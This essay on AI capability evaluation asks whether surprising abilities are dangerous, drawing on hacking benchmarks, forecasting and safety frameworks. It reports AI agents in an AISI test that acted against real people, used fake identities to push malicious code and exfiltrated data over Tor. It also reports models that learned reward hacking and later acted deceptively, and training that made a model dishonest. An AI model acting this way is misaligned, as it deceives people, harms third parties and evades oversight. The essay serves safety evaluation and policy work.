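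Faulty tests used in training can have lasting harmful effects on a model's behavior. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat in coding exercises later behaved deceptively in some other situations, and in ways resembling sabotage. An evaluator who traces a high score to a loophole may therefore still need to find out whether the model learned to exploit such loopholes in training, and what else it learned from doing so.

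### The dispute over Mythos Preview's hacking skill

It is much harder to establish whether a real ability came from deliberate training. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements rather than explicit training. But in a blog post written soon after the announcement, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks and defence.

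Hacking is well suited to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, and checking whether an attack succeeded is far easier than devising one. Models can practise on an enormous amount of free software. Anthropic already had the tools for training models to write code, and it could have turned the hacking tests from its safety evaluations into training exercises.

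Millidge's main evidence is that the gains were uneven. Mythos Preview improved hugely at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. Training a larger model on more text usually brings broad, modest gains, so when one skill improves far more than the rest, Millidge expects that the developer trained for it. Millidge calls this speculation, made without inside information.

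The uneven gains are weaker evidence than they seem. A working exploit takes many steps, so moderate progress on each can produce a large jump in the number of complete exploits. The model may have been no further ahead of the trend in hacking, measured in months, than it was in general ability.

A later comparison seems to favour Millidge. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of its attempts to exploit Firefox and Claude Opus 5 in only 52%, although the two scored about the same on the general index. If hacking skill simply followed from general ability, they should have done about equally well. However, if an exploit takes ten independent steps, success rates of about 99% and 94% per step would produce this gap. Special training could explain that small a difference per step, but so could many other differences between the models.

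Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, so it should have benefited from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. Size may explain part of the general gain. But the version released in April was much better at hacking than the early checkpoint that some outsiders had tested. Testers could already give that checkpoint hacking tasks, so its pre-training was presumably over. If so, much of the improvement came during post-training, when the model's size did not change.

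The commentator uberdavid suggests in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that training on ordinary coding tasks accidentally taught the model to hack. If the training exercises had flaws, the model would have earned rewards for finding and exploiting them, which is similar to what a hacker does. Anthropic's statement would then be true in the sense that it had not set out to teach hacking, even though the training rewarded something close to it. The large increase in gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in coding settings makes the idea plausible. But exploiting a badly written test takes far less skill than exploiting a web browser, and nobody has shown that practice with such tests makes a model better at attacking browsers.

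Anthropic has published too little for outsiders to choose between these explanations. Its system card states that the training data included internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. It adds that "substantial post-training" followed, but doesn't list the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

The company itself has much better evidence. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, had another model summarise them, and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. In about one in a thousand training episodes, the model reasoned about what would please a grader, even where this conflicted with the purpose of the task. A similar search of Mythos Preview's training could show how often it had practised finding and exploiting security flaws.

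Anthropic could also test the copies of the model it saved during training. If exploit skill rose sharply soon after security exercises began, that would support Millidge. If it rose along with general coding skill before any such exercises, that would support the company's account. The most direct test would be to repeat the post-training without any security-related tasks, though this would be expensive.

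Another developer could partly test Millidge's explanation by training an existing open model on cyberattacks. Millidge expects this to produce hacking skill similar to Mythos Preview's within a year. Success would show that such training is enough to produce the skill, but not that Anthropic used it.

Where the skill came from affects which models are likely to acquire it next. If Millidge is right, it is likely to appear in models from developers that train on cyberattacks, including smaller models. If Anthropic is right, any model that becomes good enough at coding and reasoning may acquire it, whatever its developer intends.

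### Better models, better tools or more money

Sometimes a new model gets the credit for an improvement that better elicitation could have brought out of an old one. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many times faster a model can make a piece of low-level code run. The results depended as much on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, as on the model:

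| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190-fold | 427-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399-fold | Not reported |

Mythos Preview did about twice as well as its predecessor with the standard scaffold, which a forecaster might have called a leap. The experimental scaffold improved the predecessor's result by slightly more. These figures are each model's best result, so they depend partly on luck. Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than both models, reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold.

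To separate the model's contribution from that of elicitation, evaluators can give old and new models the same prompts, tools and budget. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers. Every model had the same tools and a limit of 300 turns. The testers ran the benchmark with and without extra prompts that told a model to keep working if it stopped early or to finish if it was running out of turns. Mythos Preview developed an exploit that gave full control of the component for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so for any flaw under the same conditions. One other model succeeded on two flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Better tools therefore made some difference, but most of the gap remained.

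ExploitGym gave models two hours for each of its 898 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 through the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including successes through other flaws, the totals were 226 and 36. Nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successes thus came by a route the test's designers had not intended. These successes still showed the skill being tested, hacking, unlike those of a forecasting program trained on the grader's own data. An evaluator who discarded every unintended solution as cheating would have underestimated the model.

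It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for this skill, and the surge in reported flaws after the model's release may be due as much to the credits Anthropic gave its partners as to the model.

There is some evidence that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws for the same money. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The lead maintainer of curl, the heavily checked program in which the model found one minor flaw, saw "no evidence" that it was notably better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.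 This could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what a model reports.

A controlled comparison would vary the model and the budget separately. Suppose, for illustration, that an old model finds 10 flaws for $10,000 and 30 for $1 million, and that a new model finds 45 for $1 million. Someone who saw only the first and last figures would credit the new model with a 4.5-fold improvement. In fact,

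$$\frac{45}{10} = \frac{30}{10} \times \frac{45}{30} = 3 \times 1.5$$

so spending more money tripled the number of flaws, and changing the model raised it by half. Evaluators can make this calculation only if they still have access to the old model and run it with the larger budget.

### Business training that made a model less honest

After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic discovered that training the model in business skills and in dealing with other AI agents that might try to cheat it had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Ye and colleagues use the case as an example of ordinary-looking training data with an unexpected side effect.

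Anthropic removed the training from the next model, Opus 4.8. Both models took Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 also made less money, whether its setting for how much effort to spend on the task was "high" or "max":

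| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. More effort also does not always bring out more ability, since the "max" setting helped Opus 4.7 but nearly halved Opus 4.8's balance.

Removing a suspected cause and seeing whether the effect disappears gives much better evidence than outsiders have about where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from. The experiment is still imperfect, because Opus 4.8 may have differed from its predecessor in other ways that made it more honest. To isolate the effect of the business training, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

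The training improved the model's business skills, as Anthropic wanted, but had the unwanted side effect of making it less honest. Both changes may have the same cause. A negotiator can sometimes get a better price by lying, so training that rewards good deals might also reward dishonesty. Anthropic is now trying to develop training that improves those skills without making the model less honest.

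## Judging danger separately from surprise

Anthropic traced Opus 4.7's dishonesty partly to its business training, but finding the source of a behaviour does not show how much harm it could do. Knowing whether anyone expected it does not show this either. Foreseen and unforeseen abilities can each be dangerous or harmless, and all four combinations have occurred:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
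| **Foreseen** | Hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute has tracked since 2023 | Very difficult mathematics, where forecasters expected a top score of 40% in 2025 and the best system got 40.7% |
| **Unforeseen** | AI agents creating fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project, in July 2026 | Three-digit addition, which appeared suddenly in the largest GPT-3 model |

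An ability can become more or less surprising while its danger stays the same. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, in which researchers in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks in 2022. A year later, their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate, though the tasks were no more or less dangerous than before.

The fake identities come from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, which describes a test that went wrong. AISI gave agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps, a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious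 code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI wrote that the behaviour went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It already knew of the general idea, since it describes deception in pursuit of a goal as largely theoretical until recently. AISI was surprised less that a model could write a manipulative message than that it sent one to a stranger without being told to.

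The drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules shows how much the choice of row depends on the observer. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an arms control conference had invited the company to speak about misuse of its technology. "The thought had never previously struck us", its researchers wrote. The conference organisers had evidently thought of it, and by the time the company ran the experiment, it was looking for what it found. The ability was equally dangerous throughout, but the experiment did not establish how dangerous, because nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, not how poisonous its products were.

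Some surprises don't fit the table because an expected ability turned out to be missing. For example, forecasters expected language models to help novices in the laboratory, but they didn't. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 forecasters again after this result, and 26 had lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it.

### A foreseen danger that came early

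AISI has tested AI hacking skills with progressively harder tasks, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

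Each of these challenges tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

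Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment. A later version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show how much better the later version was.

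Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anyone following these tests would not have been surprised that models were getting better at hacking, but the speed was harder to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

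The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning defences. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings:

$$4.9 \times 8 \approx 39 \text{ months}, \qquad 4.9 \times 4.7 \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

In three months, AISI had in effect moved its estimate of when AI would complete eight-hour hacking tasks more than a year earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Only about half a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are weak evidence for a trend. Epoch AI used a wider set of tests and also found the model ahead of schedule, though only by about seven months.

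AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to break in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test.

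By then, AISI had studied the skill for three years and had shortened its forecast once. It expected models to break into better-defended networks, but not in 2026. Evaluators should therefore record separately whether people expected an ability and when they expected it to appear.

### A thousand invented abilities

These cases show that all four combinations exist, but not how common each one is. How useful surprise is as a warning depends on these frequencies, which nobody has measured, so the following numbers are invented.

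Suppose that a new model has 1,000 abilities, of which 20 are dangerous. Half of the dangerous abilities surprise the developer, and so do a tenth of the 980 harmless ones. An evaluator who flags every surprising ability will flag

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 980 = 10 + 98 = 108$$

of them. Ten of the 108 are dangerous, and the evaluator misses the other ten dangerous abilities. This is still much better than choosing 108 abilities at random, which would find about two dangerous ones. But if the evaluator declared that the flagged abilities were the dangerous ones, more than nine in ten of those verdicts would be wrong.

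Other rates give very different results:

| Share of dangerous abilities that surprise | Share of harmless abilities that surprise | Abilities flagged | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 108 | 10 (9%) | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 116 | 18 (16%) | 2 |
| 50% | 1% | About 20 | 10 (51%) | 10 |
| 90% | 1% | About 28 | 18 (65%) | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 10 (2%) | 10 |
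| 10% | 20% | 198 | 2 (1%) | 18 |

Better forecasts of harmless abilities would do most to reduce the false alarms, because there are so many more harmless abilities to be wrong about. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{\text{dangerous flags}}{\text{harmless flags}} = \frac{20}{980} \times \frac{\text{rate of surprise among dangerous abilities}}{\text{rate of surprise among harmless abilities}}$$

For half of the flagged abilities to be dangerous, dangerous abilities would have to surprise the developer 49 times as often as harmless ones. In the original example, they do so five times as often.

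In the last row, dangerous abilities are less surprising than harmless ones, so the flag is worse than choosing at random. This could happen because people watch dangerous skills more closely. AISI has years of scores for hacking, while few people keep such records for rhyming. However, close attention has not made hacking easy to predict. Forecasters did well on the 2025 benchmarks, with hacking the main exception, and hacking has surprised AISI since.

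The evaluator can get more out of the same forecasts by judging danger first. Suppose that specialists in security and biology pick out 100 of the 1,000 abilities that somebody might use to do serious harm, including all 20 dangerous ones. At the original rates, surprise flags ten dangerous abilities and eight harmless ones, so more than half of the flagged abilities are dangerous. The 82 unflagged abilities on the specialists' list still include ten dangerous ones, or about one in eight. The evaluator would therefore have to examine the whole list, but could sensibly start with the 18 surprises.

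### Reasons to worry more about an unforeseen ability

People don't prepare safeguards against behaviour they don't expect. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not foreseen that they would use it against real people. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The agents' unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It could have acted much sooner if it had expected such behaviour.

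But people can be just as unprepared for a harm they have predicted for years. CSET had named autonomous hacking as a danger, and AISI had measured its growth. Yet when Carlini and colleagues described what Mythos Preview could do, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no patch. One they described had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Programmers could not work out which lines of code to repair from a general warning that models would become good at hacking. The reports also arrived faster than people could check them. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198, while the company still had thousands of serious vulnerabilities to disclose.

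Anthropic gained some time by giving the model first to selected companies and open-source developers so they could begin repairs. It could do this because it had tested the model before a wider release, whether or not it had forecast the result. An unforeseen behaviour may also meet a safeguard that nobody designed for it, such as a careful maintainer. Surprise is therefore only indirect evidence that defences are missing, and an evaluator can usually learn more by checking the defences themselves.

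A surprise also suggests that the developer or evaluator misunderstands the system. AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, because this had not seemed clearly necessary with models trained to behave well. When it learned otherwise, it began checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

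This was a sensible response to evidence of a mistaken assumption. But a harmless surprise could also have exposed a mistaken assumption, and understanding the system better would not have reduced the predicted harm. Mythos Preview could have broken into the same networks even if AISI's hacking forecasts had been exact. Still, AISI has underestimated the speed of progress in hacking more than once, which is a good reason to bring forward work on defences.

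Finally, where there is one unknown ability, there may be others. AISI's investigation began with a single alert and uncovered several kinds of behaviour, most of which it would have missed if it had stopped at the first discovery. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 independent surprises.

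Expected improvements can also bring unknown abilities. AISI built Zero Energy because it expected models to get better at hacking. The models that solved it also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, the same improvements could affect many other skills. Evaluators should therefore look for further abilities after any large improvement, even one they expected.

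Surprise is a reason for more concern about an ability, but it isn't enough to classify the ability as dangerous. If two abilities could do equal harm, it makes sense to examine the unforeseen one first, because people have probably prepared less for it. But an evaluator should investigate a long-expected ability to take over company networks before an unexpected ability to add numbers.

### What a judgement of danger needs

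To judge danger, an evaluator needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how someone could use an ability to cause harm. In one threat model for hacking, a criminal who already has access to part of a small company's network directs an AI model to take over the rest. The Last Ones tests most of this, but not whether the criminal could get in or avoid discovery. In biology, a novice who wants to recreate a virus needs both advice and practical skill. The written troubleshooting test on which o3 matched top virologists covers only the advice, and novices in the laboratory trial got no measurable benefit from language models. Later models may help more with the practical part, but evaluators would have to repeat the trial to find out.

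The threat model also has to specify an actor. A developer can limit who uses a model kept on its own computers, but not who uses one whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a skill that only approved companies can use today may be available to criminals within about half a year. In AISI's July incident, the actor was the model itself, so screening users would not have helped.

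Two equally impressive feats can differ greatly in severity, meaning the harm that would follow if the attack succeeded. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical, because an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit. The same model wrote an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that gave complete control of a server to someone with no account on it.

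In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an epidemic that people cause and that kills more than 100,000. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Taken at face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year:

$$0.012 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}200$$

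These are only opinions about a rare event, but they show why even a small increase in probability can justify a lot of testing when the harm is so large.

The last element is the state of defences. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed that AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk without making the models any less capable.

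An evaluator has to reassess how dangerous a capability is when the actors or the defences change, even if the model stays the same. A hacking skill becomes less dangerous when companies patch their software, and more dangerous when someone publishes a downloadable model that has it. Both changes can happen without anyone discovering a new ability.

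## Writing a rule for what a surprise should trigger

In 2001, Ronald and Sipper proposed that companies review their testing of emergent technologies more strictly. They were thinking of robots and face scanners. AI developers and governments have since written many rules about dangerous abilities. Most take effect when a model reaches a stated level of a named ability, whether or not anyone expected it to.

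### Where unforeseen abilities enter current rules

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to deal with unexpected abilities by assessing risks before release, letting outside experts check the assessment, matching the terms of release to the risk, and monitoring for new abilities afterwards. Much of this now exists in some form. GovAI, a research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. These frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

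Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions, and one for AI that automates research. None covers hacking. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking skill, which was one of the year's most striking jumps in ability. The company made that decision by judgement, noting in the system card that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

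Earlier versions of the policy relied more on prediction. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective computing power, between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. It dropped this requirement in October 2024 because nobody could confidently predict how large the margin should be. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks". Any rule about surprise faces the same difficulty, because it has to provide both fixed tests whose results forecasters can predict and the freedom to try new tests that might reveal unforeseen abilities.

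OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability counts as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. An ability that nobody has thought of cannot meet the requirement to be measurable, because nobody has a measure for it. OpenAI can place an ability that has begun to worry it in the Research Categories, but somebody has to notice the ability first. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

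Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also names abilities and sets Critical Capability Levels for them. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that the company lists both levels for automated AI research as "not reached" by its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch puts the probability that Google DeepMind will report crossing such a level by the end of 2027 at about 31%. FutureSearch did not need the company's cooperation to make this forecast, and anyone can check it later.

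The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest towards covering what developers did not foresee. Its measures include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, and estimates of when a developer will reach its next risk tier. California's SB 53, signed two months later, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The duty to report depends on what a model did or what harm followed, so developers would not have to report a harmless surprise.

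For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm", and SB 53 also uses the word "foreseeable". Courts usually ask what a reasonable person could have foreseen, not what the defendant foresaw, so failing to look for a risk is unlikely to excuse a developer. If an outside panel had put the chance of a dangerous ability at one in five, the developer would have trouble arguing that the ability was unforeseeable.

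### The threshold that compares progress with expectations

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest of its thresholds to a test based on surprise. A model can meet it by being able to replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost. The other way is for AI progress to double in speed:

$$\frac{\text{current rate of progress}}{\text{the higher of the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate}} \ge 2$$

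Both rates in the denominator assume no significant help from AI, and the earlier rate must have lasted for at least three generations of models. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. AI must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Strictly speaking, this tests for a trend break rather than for surprise, because Anthropic could predict the doubling perfectly and still cross the threshold.

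Even with a number written down, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August 2026 the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's own estimate that progress had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is just above or just below 2. Ajeya Cotra concluded from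 the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. As Zinner describes, it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said that its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the declaration was about where research is heading.

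Acting on expectations allows an earlier response, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not let METR publish the forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers know that Anthropic expects a great deal from its next models, but they will not be able to check how accurate its forecasts were.

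### Why a developer might forecast badly

A developer that records no forecast can decide after seeing the result whether to say it was surprised. It can tell investors that it had expected a strong score, and tell a regulator that nobody could have foreseen the same ability.

A vague forecast leaves almost as much room for interpretation. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official timeline, but Redwood's analyst had to work out what the prediction meant before judging it. Anthropic set a more precise safety goal in February 2026. It aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least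 as good at finding ways round certain safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October. This goal had a date and a test, but Anthropic stated its "moderate confidence" without a number, so nobody can score it.

Penalties for surprises create a different problem, because they give a developer a reason to stop looking. Suppose that a search for an ability costs t days of delay and has a probability π of finding something. If the developer finds something, reporting it costs another c days. If the developer doesn't look, outsiders will find the ability with probability q, and the developer will then pay a penalty equivalent to P days. Looking is cheaper only if

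$$t + \pi c < \pi q P, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{c + t/\pi}{q}$$

If a search takes one day and has a one-in-twenty chance of finding something that causes a 20-day delay, and outsiders would find half of what the developer misses, the penalty must exceed 80 days to make searching worthwhile. If a regulator makes the search compulsory, the developer only has to decide whether to report what it finds, and a penalty of more than 40 days is enough. A compulsory search therefore works better than penalties alone, though somebody still has to check that the developer searched properly.

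### Outside forecasters, sealed predictions and track records

Outside forecasters have less reason than developers to bias their predictions, but they know less about the model. For its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit the published summary. Assessors now sometimes get much closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations worked in a secure environment on its premises, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such access takes up the developer's staff time, requires it to give up some secrecy, and gives the assessors a reason to stay on good terms with their host. This does not always make assessors lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately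 support its conclusion about automated research.

Sealing a forecast lets a forecaster keep a prediction secret and later prove what it was. The forecaster runs the text through a hash function, a formula that converts any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The forecaster publishes the code at once and the text later, and anyone can check that the two match. The text must include some random characters, or a rival could hash every likely forecast until one matched the code. Howe used a similar public record to show that every prediction was made before the data existed. Howe had also written down conditions for abandoning particular claims, and reported when four of them were met.

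Sealing alone doesn't stop a developer from filing one high forecast and one low one, then opening only the one that turns out right. An independent registry can prevent this by numbering every forecast and opening them all on a fixed date. It can then publish each forecaster's average score, which exposes anyone who hedges. But exposing hedging this way takes about twenty forecasts, so a track record helps little with a developer's first model.

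### What still helps once the ability exists

How much anyone can still do about a surprising ability depends on who has the model when it comes to light:

| When the ability comes to light | What the developer can still do | What is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | Stop, change the training, start building safeguards | Very little |
| After training, before staff use the model | Keep it off internal systems and test further | Preparing during training |
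| While staff are using it | Restrict access and search the logs | Preventing what it has already done internally |
| After public release on the developer's computers | Add filters, close accounts, withdraw the model | Preventing harm already done |
| After anyone can download it | Warn people and help them strengthen their defences | Recalling the model |

Anthropic reached the second row in time with Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, the first time it had done this for any model. Wide internal use began on 24 February, and Anthropic then had six weeks to test the model's hacking skill before announcing a restricted release.

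OpenAI had less time with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out a critical level of hacking skill. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that level, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's framework had included the level long before any model reached it, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the response. Naming a danger in advance gains little time unless someone also decides how to respond. Some responses also require substantial computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

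How often developers test also matters. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, with separate updates for some models. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{3/4.7} \approx 1.6 \quad \text{in three months, and} \quad 2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4 \quad \text{in six}$$

A developer can also hold back a release without waiting for a surprise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring risk assessments, auditing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

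### A draft rule

The following rule combines these remedies. Its numbers are illustrative, and a regulator or developer could choose others, provided it did so before testing.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | A public list of abilities with written threat models, plus a tenth of all testing time for abilities not on the list |
| Observer | The average of three forecasts, from the developer, an outside panel and a trend formula |
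| Information | One file for all three, with earlier models' scores and the training plan. A registry seals the forecasts before training starts |
| Metric | One fixed test per ability, with a pass mark at the level where the threat model becomes realistic |
| Elicitation budget | Fixed time, money and tools for each task, with the same for the previous model |
| Surprise threshold | Any score that the average forecast gave at most a 2% chance of reaching |
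| Tolerated false alarms | No more than one release in five, if the forecasts are sound |
| Cause check | Whether the test was faulty, within 5 working days. Where the ability came from, within 15 |
| Danger check | Required for every ability that reaches its pass mark, expected or not, and for any worrying ability found outside the list |
| Response | Safeguards ready by the end of training if the forecast gives the pass mark a chance of 20% or more. No wider access during a check |
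| Review | The registry opens and scores all forecasts twice a year, and an auditor repeats part of the testing |

The rule requires a danger check when a model reaches the pass mark, and a search for the cause and for related abilities when it beats the forecast. A surprise alone can delay a release, but it is never enough to determine whether the model is dangerous.

The rule doesn't score an ability as a surprise if nobody put it on the list, because there is no forecast to compare it with. If testers find an unlisted ability that looks harmful, they report it directly to specialists, so the developer cannot avoid specialist review by leaving an ability off the list.

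### One case from forecast to decision

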